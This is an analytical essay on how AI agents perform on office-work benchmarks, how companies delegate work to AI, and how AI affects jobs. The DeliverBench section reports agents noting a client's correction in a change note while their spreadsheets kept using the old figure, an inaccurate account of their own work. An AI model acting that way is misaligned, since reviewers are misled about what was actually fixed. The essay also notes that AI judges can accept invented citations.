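### Ratings from AI judges

Experts need over an hour to grade each GDPval comparison, so testing every new model this way is expensive. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, a cheaper version of the 220 public tasks graded by AI models. In a version released in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at an Elo rating of 1,000. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 1,818. Under the Elo formula, that 818-point gap means Fable 5 should win about 99 out of 100 comparisons against a professional.

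Experts would be unlikely to agree, given that the best win-or-tie rate with human judges was 74 per cent only four months earlier. Models improved in those months, but AI judges may also be too generous to AI work. Patwardhan and colleagues built their own AI grader, which agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent agreement between two experts. The grader was based on GPT-5 and agreed with experts less often when it assessed the work of OpenAI's more capable models.

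Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the current version, no longer has a human reference point. It sets the scale by giving one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rating of 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. With margins of error of about 25 points either way, the three are effectively tied. Opus 5.5 should beat the DeepSeek model about 82 per cent of the time, but the table doesn't show how often it would beat a person, and people would not necessarily still be at 1,000. The newest models would very probably do better than 74 per cent with human judges, though these ratings can't show by how much.

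### Freelance projects

AI has done far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from real freelance jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which together took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. In one project, a client supplies photographs of earbuds and wants a 3D model and five animations. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good, so it is comparable to GDPval's win-or-tie rate.

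The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent when the benchmark came out. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, or 38 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent.

Some of this rise comes from better test conditions. Agents originally had only an hour and little of the relevant software, but they now have up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticises the work as a demanding client might, and the first revises it. A company could set up its own agents similarly, so the higher scores are arguably more realistic.

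Brand and Burnham's comparison helps explain why the scores in February were so far apart:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the tasks | Written by experts | Real freelance jobs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, animations, designs, audio |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Only what is needed |
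| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

They suggested two reasons: the freelance projects take longer, and models are weaker at visual and audio work than at text. Later results support the second. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken a person, agents did no worse on the longer ones. A model may take minutes to do drawing or coding that would take a person hours, but most models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly. APEX-Agents also shows that short tasks can be hard. Its tasks take about two hours, and the best score in February was 30 per cent.

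Length may still matter for tasks of the same kind. In GDPval, models won most often on tasks that take a person under two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. A similar decline could be hard to see among the freelance projects, because they vary so much and agents succeeded at so few of them.

The low automation rate is therefore weak evidence that AI would fail at a market report, which is much more like the tasks in GDPval. The rate is more relevant to the budgeting company's launch video.

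The Center for AI Safety also used the freelance projects to test an AI judge, which opened the files and decided whether a client would accept the work. The Center adjusted the judge until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched that of human evaluators, then tried it on two new models. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 per cent. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 and 8.3 per cent. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

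One bathroom design shows how an AI judge can make mistakes. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the finished room, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A judge that looked only at the picture might miss the mismatch, which is obvious to anyone who opens the 3D model. Spreadsheets and reports are easier for an AI to inspect than 3D models, so the judges in GDPval-AA may be more accurate. Even so, GDPval-AA's ranking of AI models deserves more trust than the implied 99 per cent win rate against people.

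GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also share a limitation. The agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and submits one set of files, without asking a question or hearing that the client has changed the plan. Brand and Burnham therefore think very high scores on such tests would change jobs without ending them. People would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

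### Finding requirements in emails and chats

AA-Briefcase is closer to office work, and one of its four projects is in product management. The others are in data science, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks, which experts from companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months developing. Each project lasts several weeks and has up to five tasks a week, such as producing a financial model, a board presentation or a design mock-up.

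The agent has to find what it needs in nearly 2,000 source files, which contain more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages. Some of these sources contradict each other. In the budgeting company, a lawyer might write in an email that the app can't show one partner's spending to the other without written consent, then add in a chat three weeks later that a tick box is enough. An agent that found only the email would specify a paper consent form instead of a tick box.

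Artificial Analysis grades each deliverable in three ways. A rubric lists pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the agent used the right evidence and reached the right conclusion. AI judges also compare pairs of deliverables, once for the quality of the analysis and once for the presentation. Grading these separately helps distinguish correct reports from those that only look professional.

At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate but met every criterion on only 3 per cent of tasks, or about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks.

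The 3 per cent understates how well the agents did, because a task counts as failed if it fails a single check. An agent that passed 17 out of 20 checks on every task would still score zero. A manager might be happy to correct three mistakes in such a document, provided she could find them. But on 31 tasks every model failed at least half of the checks, so many deliverables needed much more than a few corrections.

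Pass rates fell as the checks required more files. The stronger models passed about 55 per cent of the checks that required only the prompt, and about 40 per cent of those that required five or more source files. Difficulty with searching explains only some of the failures, since these models also failed nearly half of the checks that required no searching.

Weaker models often missed relevant files, submitted unusable work, or submitted nothing. Stronger models more often completed the work but left out some requirements, including some that appeared only in the source files. A manager may find these omissions harder to notice because the document looks finished.

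The best results were expensive for AI, though not compared with consultants' fees. Fable 5 cost more than $31 a task on average, while the cheapest model cost about 4 cents. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of a professional's time on a public GDPval task at $361.

The scores could be too high because the AI judges can't confirm that a cited source supports a claim. According to Artificial Analysis's instructions to the judges, they see the agent's deliverable and the rubric but never the source files. If a check requires a citation, they have to accept one that is specific and well formed. An invented citation could therefore pass, unless another check on the same task contained the right answer.

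### Newer ratings and shorter runs

The best models have clearly improved on AA-Briefcase since June. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the current leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 comes first with an Elo rating of 1,811, followed by Opus 5.5 with 1,796 and Fable 5.2, released in November, with 1,781. Claude Opus 5, released in July, has 1,653. With a 158-point lead, Sonnet 5.5 would be expected to beat it about 71 per cent of the time.

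These ratings combine the rubric checks with the judgements of analysis and presentation. They don't show whether the 3 per cent pass rate from June is now 5 per cent or 50. They also don't show how the agents compare with people, because the leaderboard lists only AI models and the scale gives 1,000 points to GPT-5.5 at a medium setting. A product manager deciding whether to hand over a project would learn more from a current pass rate and a score for a human team.

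A new model can also get better at one kind of work and worse at another. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it about 90 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on AA-Briefcase but about 45 points below it on GDPval-AA. Even within AA-Briefcase, the model's analysis improved while its presentation got worse.

Astra may have stopped work too early on the GDPval tasks. It averaged 24 turns (rounds of the agent's loop), compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for two of Anthropic's leading models. But more turns don't necessarily help. At the AA-Briefcase launch, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash took about 88 turns per task, among the most of any model, yet its rating was about 720 points below Fable 5's. How an agent uses its turns seems to matter more. Fable 5 viewed images of its own work about 21 times per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, another Google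 model, rarely did and often submitted pages it had never viewed.

### When later work depends on earlier work

Although AA-Briefcase's projects last for weeks, each agent starts every task in a separate run. If a later task depends on an earlier one, the agent may get the same standard version of the earlier work as every other model, so a bad forecast in the second week can't spoil the board presentation in the fourth. At the budgeting company, the same forecast would determine the price, the launch budget and how many support staff to hire, so an error in it could carry through to the board presentation.

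In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) let such errors spread. They worked with 13 experts to reconstruct 11 real projects that had originally taken weeks or months. None is in product management, but one, a strategy project for a manufacturer, uses industry comparisons and profiles of possible partners. The others include projects in company finance, auditing, contract drafting and interior design.

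The projects contain 150 subtasks in total, with 6 to 21 in each. The agent keeps its own files from one subtask to the next, including any mistakes in them. Almost two-thirds of the 661 input files arrive after a project starts, and simulated clients comment on what the agent submits. The agent then has to work out which of its earlier files need to change. At the end, it hands over a complete package.

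An AI judge scores each subtask when the agent submits it. It then scores the final package on the quality of each file, whether the files are consistent with each other, and whether the client could use the package as a whole. The judge's verdicts matched experts' on 93 per cent of the 478 final decisions that were checked, but the check covered only one agent and three projects.

| Model | Average subtask score | Final score | Difference |
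| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7 | 63.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 73.2 | 60.4 | 12.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.9 | 58.2 | 15.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 63.0 | 44.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.1 | 40.4 | 17.7 |

Every model did worse on the final package than on its subtasks. The gap was much larger on the strategy project, the closest of the 11 to market research, where it ranged from 24 to 38 points. Claude Opus 5 averaged 87 on that project's subtasks but scored 59 on the final package, so a manager who had approved each piece as it arrived would have had little warning of the drop.

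The judge bases the final score on some of the subtask criteria and new ones about the package as a whole, so the gap reflects more than the damage from spreading errors. The final files also had problems other than contradicting each other. The models' average scores ranged from 38.1 to 65.7 for the quality of individual final files and from 50.9 to 73.0 for agreement between files.

Four of the eight cases in which an agent scored higher on the final package than on its subtasks came from a single six-subtask project on trading stock-market futures. A project this short should give errors fewer chances to spread, but one project is weak evidence, and much of its output was code and calculations.

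Liu and colleagues don't report how the original human teams' packages would score, so a score of 65.0 isn't necessarily worse than a professional's. The agents were also far quicker than the human teams, with GPT-5.6 Sol taking about two hours per project and Claude Opus 5 about ten and a half. Claude's lead of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance, since each agent did each project only once. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 might do better.

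### A correction that stayed in the notes

One of the finance projects shows how an error persists. An investor studying a manufacturing group needs to know how much money the group will require. GLM 5.2 prepares a workbook that includes a schedule of future spending on buildings and equipment.

1. The schedule contains a payment of 48.4 million yuan for 2026.
2. New feedback arrives with the correct amount, 42.5 million.
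3. The agent records the correct amount in the workbook's change note.
4. It leaves 48.4 million in the schedule, and the workbook goes on calculating with that figure.

The payment is now about 5.9 million yuan (14 per cent) too high, and any total that includes it is also too high. The note makes the mistake harder to catch, because a reviewer checking whether the agent had dealt with the feedback would probably read it first and conclude that the agent had.

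The budgeting company could make the same mistake with a price. Suppose the sales team lowers the yearly price of a shared account from $40 to $36. The agent updates the launch plan and mentions the change in its summary, but the revenue forecast still uses $40. If 10,000 couples subscribe, the forecast is $40,000 too high, and the company may hire someone it can't afford.

The other agents made similar mistakes. In the interior design project, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recorded that the client wanted a chest of drawers instead of a dressing table, but its list of current decisions still included keeping the dressing table. In a data preparation project, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted in a closing memo that some missing data had arrived. Its task list still gave that data as the reason for the delay, so the next person would have asked for data the team already had.

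The agents usually went wrong in following through on feedback, which was evidently harder for them than understanding it. In an audit project, reviewers raised several problems, and all seven agents met the criteria that directly addressed them. Only four passed the check on whether they had carried the changes through to the other affected work, and only one passed the check on whether a reader could trace the changes across the files.

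It would help to search every file for old numbers, which software can do in seconds, and to have the forecast take the price from a single shared cell so that it updates automatically. Conclusions are harder to fix this way. In the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its summary that nobody had verified whether the records were complete, but left a claim of a complete sample in its detailed working paper. With no old number to search for, the agent had to recognise that the two statements contradicted each other.

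Agreement between files also doesn't prove that they are right. If an agent copies a wrong market size into a spreadsheet, a memo and a slide deck, all three will match. On an investigation into a company's payments, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 for agreement between files but only 60 for whether the client could use the package. Among other things, it hadn't made clear which approvals were still needed or the order of the final review.

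Agents can also repair their own mistakes. Earlier in the same investigation, Claude had failed to submit a required workbook of transactions and scored zero on that subtask. During the next subtask, it noticed that the file was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows, from data it had saved. It scored 84.1 on the final package, the best result of any agent on that project. Claude had a good chance of noticing this error because later work referred to the missing file. An old price in a forecast is harder to notice because the spreadsheet still calculates without an error message.

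## What companies hand over and what people keep

An agent that makes such mistakes can still save a company a lot of work if somebody checks the results. Most product teams now use AI for writing and summarising, but many product managers hesitate to hand over work they will have to answer for. Companies that use AI heavily say they are hiring less because of it, though few have laid anyone off. The claim that cheaper software will increase demand for product managers has much weaker support.

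### What Microsoft's product managers delegate

*Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of what product managers hand over to AI. Between April and June 2025, the researchers emailed a survey to 5,111 product managers in one division of Microsoft, and 885 replied. They also interviewed 15 of them and, with the consent of 731, checked how often those 731 used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

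Of those who didn't manage other people, 62 per cent said they used AI daily or almost daily. They mostly used it for documents:

| Task | Share who use AI for it |
| --- | --- |
| Drafting or improving documents | 73% |
| Summarising documents | 52% |
| Brainstorming | 35% |
| Writing emails and other messages | 33% |
| User research or data analysis | 22% |
| Prototypes and code | 12% |
| Learning a new skill | 9% |

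Someone who once had AI tidy a paragraph counts the same here as someone who has it write every specification. The researchers used the Copilot logs only to count requests, so the figures for each task depend on what people reported. People who reported using AI more often tended to send more requests, but the correlation was only 0.37.

The 22 per cent for user research and data analysis looks low, given how well models find customer needs in transcripts. Some of these product managers probably leave that work to specialists, and others may not have known in spring 2025 that AI could do it. The figure for code is almost certainly out of date, because coding agents have improved a lot since then.

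Most people agreed that AI often saved them time (81 per cent) and improved their work (72 per cent), but 56 per cent said their work took no less effort than before. One person used AI to turn a research paper into a working prototype in under two hours, a job that would otherwise have taken a day or two. Seven people wrote that they couldn't think of any time AI had saved them, and one of them compared it to an incompetent assistant.

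### Who answers for the result

Ulloa and colleagues sort people's reasons for keeping a task into three groups: professional identity, accountability, and how they and their colleagues feel about using AI. For example, a former journalist wouldn't let AI dilute their voice, and some felt discouraged by teammates who were against AI. Almost everyone was happy to hand over meeting notes and formatting.

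Because they were accountable for the results, people hesitated to let AI produce specifications and journey maps, which are diagrams of what a customer does and feels at each stage of using a product. But one was glad that AI could turn brainstorming notes into product requirements, and another wanted it to handle reminders and status updates and leave the "thought work" to people.

One product manager had handed a newsletter over to AI. They wrote that the AI was now responsible for it, "but I am still accountable", because it went out under their name and any mistakes would reflect on them. Another wrote that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors".

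Some of this reluctance should fade as AI work becomes easier to check. One person couldn't trust AI's output without a quick way to check it. A tool that linked each requirement to the interview or email it came from would partly solve that problem. But a company also wants someone it can question, overrule or dismiss when a launch goes wrong, and more accurate models won't change that.

The accountable person doesn't necessarily have to do the work. Executives already answer for reports that their staff write, and the newsletter's owner had stopped writing it. Accountability is a good reason for a product manager to approve a specification, but a much weaker reason to draft it. At the budgeting company, an agent could write the rules for which purchases each partner can see. If the product manager approved the rules without reading them and the app then revealed a birthday present, customers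 would still blame the company.

Delegating carelessly to AI can also push work onto colleagues. One person described teammates who passed on AI text without revising it, leaving someone else to put in "a lot of labor" improving it. Some of the heavy use may be for show. A quarter of the managers reported pressure from leaders to use AI more, and one person complained of colleagues flooding channels with trivial AI experiments to look relevant.

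Microsoft sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them, so product managers at other companies probably used AI less at the time. All seven researchers are affiliated with Microsoft. Only 17 per cent of the people they emailed replied, so the survey may overrepresent people with strong opinions about AI.

### Interviews at 58 companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a newer study published in November, draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies. All of the companies use Claude, which Anthropic sells, so the study leaves out businesses that tried Claude and gave up. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the researchers chose the companies for their range, which included law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies. The percentages therefore describe these customers and don't generalize to the whole economy.

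The technology site Huxiu breaks down the benefits of AI in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Among the uses whose results the interviewees described, 55 per cent raised the company's output, 19 per cent cut costs and 7 per cent directly benefited employees, mostly by sparing them tedious work. The remaining 19 per cent presumably includes uses that had produced no benefit. According to Faisal, about half of the uses that raised output sped up or extended existing work. The other half, a little over a quarter of the total, improved products and services or created new ones.

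The evidence for these benefits comes from what people chose to tell the interviewers. One executive found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend that time walking their dogs.

Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, but only two had cut positions through automation and laid people off. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, attributes most of the reduction to companies that expected to grow without adding staff, and about a third to companies not replacing people who resigned. Contractors were more exposed than employees, with nine companies cutting outsourced work such as software development and customer service. One executive dropped an overseas design firm because AI was faster, better and cheaper. A smaller number of companies said AI had led them to hire more.

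Planned cuts in hiring may not all happen. One company introduced an AI tool for approving documents, hoping that each reviewer would handle twice as many and that the company could cut the next year's hiring by over 90 per cent. Huxiu reports that the reviewers were hard to persuade. Some finished a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten, and managers considered offering gift cards to speed them up.

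Another company decided it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its database themselves. Neely objects that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. The executives may also need someone to question their results. If an executive at the budgeting company asked how many couples use the app, an AI might count every account with two bank cards, including accounts that belong to one person. An executive in a hurry might miss this mistake, which an analyst would probably notice.

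In some of the product examples, AI did the work well but the company couldn't use the result. An equipment manufacturer found that AI could translate its product's interface into ten languages easily and at almost no cost. It abandoned the feature because offering it would have committed the company to years of support, and it had no customer service staff who could help people in all those languages.

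A chief technology officer in the study called Claude a terrible product manager, saying that deciding which features matter depends heavily on human taste. This is one executive's opinion, and taste is hard to test. Some companies have acted consistently with that view by combining product management, design, programming and testing into a single role, so that one person makes the decisions and AI does more of the work that follows.

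### More output than people can read

A person who has to answer for AI's work also needs time to read it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that employees there already have too much to read. By August 2026, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

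The average conceals large differences between teams, which Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists:

| Team | Hours to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The calculation assumes that a token, the unit of text that a model processes, is three-quarters of a word on average and that people read 250 words a minute:

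hours = tokens × 0.75 / 250 / 60

For someone in marketing, 12 hours of reading a week means about 180,000 words, or roughly two novels. Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of an agent's output is working notes or drafts that it later replaces. But checking a market share against its source takes much longer than reading the number, so reading time alone can understate the work of reviewing a short report.

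Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. This is weaker evidence of a problem than the reading times, because idle agents are fine as long as people get the work they need. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

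Employees have responded by putting more effort into managing agents. The share of Claude sessions devoted to this rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Managing agents includes having one agent review another's work or sort its requests by urgency, which saves reading time but may let through mistakes that both agents are prone to. The median employee also spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown.

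One of Anthropic's product design teams used to write short text for the company's website, such as the greeting people see when they open Claude. In spring 2026 it handed that whole task to AI and moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Anthropic has plenty of that work, but people at a company that makes budgeting software or shampoo might have no similar work to move to if AI took over their task.

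Anthropic has an obvious interest in these findings, and it was preparing to sell shares when it published them. Outside researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The study's researchers also acknowledge a weakness in the productivity evidence. They compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, but the timing of adoption wasn't random, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Someone about to start a large coding project may have been more likely to try an agent that month.

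### AI use and jobs in the two occupations

Anthropic has also estimated how much of each occupation's work people do with Claude. It counts a task as covered if a language model could in theory do it and people use Claude for it often enough at work. A covered task counts fully if people hand it over completely, and half if they do it with Claude's help. An occupation's score is the average over all its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

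Suppose analysts spend 40 per cent of their time writing reports, 30 per cent analysing data and 30 per cent meeting clients. If Claude's users hand over the reports completely, get help with the analysis and don't use Claude for the meetings, the occupation scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0, or 55 per cent. The score is based on what Claude's users do, not on tracking individual analysts, so any one analyst could never use AI at all.

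In March 2026, market research analysts and marketing specialists scored 65 per cent on this measure, the fifth-highest figure of any occupation. Programmers scored highest, at 75 per cent. The analysts' most automated task was preparing reports that illustrate data and explain complex findings in writing. Agents also do best at this task in tests. The measure leaves out other companies' models, so total AI use could be higher.

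Product managers don't have a comparable score because the US classification of occupations doesn't list them separately. Official employment statistics don't either, so they can't show whether demand for product managers is rising or falling. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of analyst jobs dates from 2024, before today's agents existed, and its projected growth is only a forecast, so neither is evidence that AI hasn't reduced the number of these jobs.

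Even up-to-date vacancy figures would need careful reading, because companies also hire less when sales are weak, when borrowing is expensive, or when they hired too many people a few years earlier. An executive talking to an AI company about AI may find it easy to attribute a drop in hiring to AI, and greater efficiency sounds better to investors than falling sales.

One way to separate the two causes is to compare occupations that face the same downturn but use AI to different degrees. Suppose vacancies for market research analysts fell by 20 per cent in a year, while vacancies for event planners, who depend on the same marketing budgets, fell by 15 per cent. If AI can do little of an event planner's job, budget cuts probably caused most of the decline in analyst vacancies, and AI might account for the other 5 percentage points. The finding that two-thirds of companies reported hiring less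 does not include such a comparison.

Anthropic's own hiring is more informative because the company was growing fast, so weak sales can't explain the drop in junior hiring. Junior staff fell from 27 per cent of its new technical hires in early 2025 to 9 per cent, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Hiring managers say they now care more about judgement and the ability to work independently. But young companies also tend to want more experienced staff as they grow, and we can't tell from one company how much of the change is due to that.

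Anthropic reports only "tentative signs" that employers across the wider US economy are hiring fewer recent graduates and other early-career workers. If this continues, the number of analysts employed could grow as projected while first analyst jobs become harder to get.

### Does cheaper coding increase demand for product managers?

Many people in the software industry expect companies to need more people to decide what to build. They argue that this decision becomes the bottleneck once AI makes software quick to build.

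Suppose a product manager needs two weeks to decide on a feature, and a team of engineers needs eight weeks to build it. One product manager can then keep four teams busy. If AI makes building five times faster, each team finishes in 1.6 weeks, and one product manager can no longer keep even one team fully busy. To keep all its engineers busy, a company would need five times as many product managers.

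But the company could instead employ fewer engineers, or let engineers make more of the decisions. AI could also speed up decisions. If a prototype takes two hours to build, a product manager can show couples three versions of shared accounts instead of spending a week arguing about which one couples would prefer.

The delay may also have other causes. The equipment manufacturer needed support staff before it could offer more languages, and a law firm in the same study gave up building its own recruitment software because somebody would have had to maintain it. Building a page faster doesn't bring in more visitors for an A/B test, so the budgeting company would still wait just as long for a result.

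The best direct evidence goes against the simple claim that companies run short of product managers when their engineers produce more code. Engineers at Anthropic submitted five times as many code changes as they had six months earlier. The company has 17 engineers for each product manager, and Hochstein, who had expected this ratio to fall, reports that it has been rising.

The ratio doesn't show that Anthropic is cutting product managers, since their number could be growing more slowly than the number of engineers. Anthropic is also unusual because many of its engineers use the products they build, so they can judge a coding tool better than they could judge an app for couples who argue about money. A company whose engineers have little in common with its customers might need more product managers.

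The evidence better supports the weaker claim that people still make most of the decisions about what to do. Anthropic reports that in sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, people make about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. These people aren't necessarily product managers, though, and Claude already makes the other 30 per cent of the planning decisions.

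The claim that faster building creates a shortage of decisions may not yet apply to most product teams, because their building may not be much faster. *AI use widespread in product teams, but confidence lags* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey of 244 product professionals by the Product-Led Alliance. Although 93.9 per cent of their teams used AI, only 18.9 per cent of respondents said it had made delivery faster.

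Only 11.5 per cent said AI had made them more confident about what to build. That fits the idea that deciding what to build is still the hard part, though it was hard before AI too. Mixpanel, which sponsored the survey, sells software for analysing how people use products, so it benefits if teams feel they need help with such decisions.

The combined roles in the 58-company study suggest that companies might come to value product judgement more highly while advertising fewer jobs with "product manager" in the title. An engineer who can build a feature in a day has good reason to learn how to interview customers, and a product manager who can build a prototype may need fewer engineers. Some of Microsoft's product managers expected the two jobs to converge.

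## What separates the steps AI does well from those it does badly

Agents pass about 95 per cent of Mercor's consulting tasks, yet language models are hardly better than guessing at picking the winner of an A/B test. None of the five common explanations for gaps like this fits every step. They are that AI does well when the output is easy to check, when the task is fully specified, when the context is written down, when feedback comes soon, or when nobody has to answer for the result. By late 2026 AI did well at steps with complete instructions and written context, but it also did well at some steps with neither. Easy checking probably explains why AI got good at programming so early, and accountability mostly explains which steps companies choose to keep for people.

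### Five explanations and nine steps

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and another reader might change several of them.

| Step | Cheap to check | Fully specified | Context written down | Feedback soon | Nobody answers for it | How well AI has done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare rivals' prices, calculate from files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Very well |
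| Find needs in transcripts | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly | Well |
| Write one document from full instructions | Partly | Yes | Yes | Within days | No | Well |
| Interview users from a guide | Partly | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly | Like an ordinary trained interviewer |
| Generate product ideas | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Well, judging by ratings |
| Answer surveys in place of people | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | Well at ranking familiar products, otherwise badly |
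| Forecast an A/B test | Only for past tests | Yes | No | Within weeks | Yes | Badly |
| Keep a project's files consistent | Partly | No, it keeps changing | Yes, but scattered | Partly | No | Unevenly |
| Choose what to build | No | No | Partly | No | No | Little evidence of success |

The rows between the first and last are more useful for choosing between the five explanations, because all five make nearly the same prediction about the first and last rows.

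Models are bad at predicting which of two pages will get more subscriptions, even though the question is clearly specified. They lack information about how these particular visitors behave, which nobody has written down before the test. This favours missing context over poor specification as the explanation for why AI does some steps badly. But written context isn't always enough. In DeliverBench, agents recorded a client's correction in their own notes but left the old figure in the spreadsheet.

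Idea generation is the hardest step to explain, since four of the five explanations suggest that AI should struggle with it. AI does it well partly because bad ideas can be discarded with little harm, unlike wrong prices in a report. So how much harm a mistake does matters as well as how hard it is to spot, and none of the five explanations accounts for that harm.

The evidence that AI does well at steps with slow feedback, such as product ideas and customer needs, comes from people's ratings, which take minutes, and not from sales. AI may therefore be good at the part of these steps that gets quick feedback and no better than people at the rest.

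Whether a person is accountable for a step hardly predicts how well AI does it. A product manager is accountable for the specification as well as the decision behind it, yet AI writes good specifications.

### The verification argument

The best-known of the five explanations is that AI does well at steps whose results are easy to check. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, set it out in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He argues that in the 1980s, the best way to predict whether computers would take over a task was to ask whether somebody could specify the method, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he thinks it is better to ask whether somebody can verify the result.

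His reason is a training method called reinforcement learning, which works roughly like this:

1. A model attempts a task many times.
2. An automatic check scores each attempt.
3. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it becomes more likely to do what it did in the high-scoring attempts.
4. The developer repeats this with thousands of other tasks.

The method avoids Polanyi's paradox because nobody has to explain how to do the task. But the model must be able to restart the task, attempt it many times and get an automatic score. Karpathy says that without such a score, developers have to train the model to imitate human examples or hope that skills it learned on other tasks carry over.

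Software fits these conditions unusually well. Suppose an agent is writing the budgeting app's private categories. A programmer can write a test that marks a purchase as private and checks that it doesn't appear on the partner's phone. A computer can run the test in a second, run a thousand copies at once, and delete everything afterwards. The decision to build private categories fits them poorly, because the company can make it only once, has to wait months for the result, and can't undo its effects on customers.

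Jason Wei, an AI researcher, states the same idea as a "law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025): the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei considers a task verifiable when everyone agrees what a good solution is, and when checks take seconds, can run in parallel, closely track quality, and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. A sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, while an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. A new diet takes a minute to propose and years to test, and product strategy is closer to this case.

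Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to verify. But he also says that benchmarks without these properties would struggle to become popular. If so, there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with, and we can't tell from the record how AI would have done on them.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* is a more direct test. It used tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. GPT-5.4 rated each task on about 25 factors, such as whether the agent could easily check its own score and whether known methods were enough. The analysis compared those ratings with how much better or worse four recent models had done than the task's length would predict. Whether known methods were enough was the only factor that was statistically significant in the expected direction, and it was barely significant,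 on only one of three measures.

This null result is only weak evidence against the law, because the set includes only tasks that are easy to check, since a program can score them all automatically. But it does suggest that among such tasks, differences in how easy they are to check don't explain much about how well AI does them.

### Training against rubrics

A market report has no equivalent of a software test. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key, and a rubric does this for reports. A second model marks each report against the rubric, and the share of criteria it meets becomes the score in step 2 of the training. The expert writes the rubric once, in a few hours, and the second model can then mark thousands of reports.

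Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that this kind of checking will also spread to finished work. He imagines documents with a checklist, completed by several models, confirming that the facts are right, the logic is consistent, the main idea is new and the writing is readable. I expect product managers would find this useful, but a launch plan could pass all four checks and still be for the wrong product.

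The main objection to rubrics is that they contain only what the people writing them could put into words. Suppose an analyst reads a report on budgeting apps that meets all twenty of her criteria, but it still seems wrong to her. An hour later she realises that it treats banks as minor rivals because their spending charts are free, when that is why they are a threat. She had no criterion for this because she had never needed to state it. Training can make the problem worse if it rewards a model only for meeting the listed criteria, because nothing then encourages the model to get anything else right.

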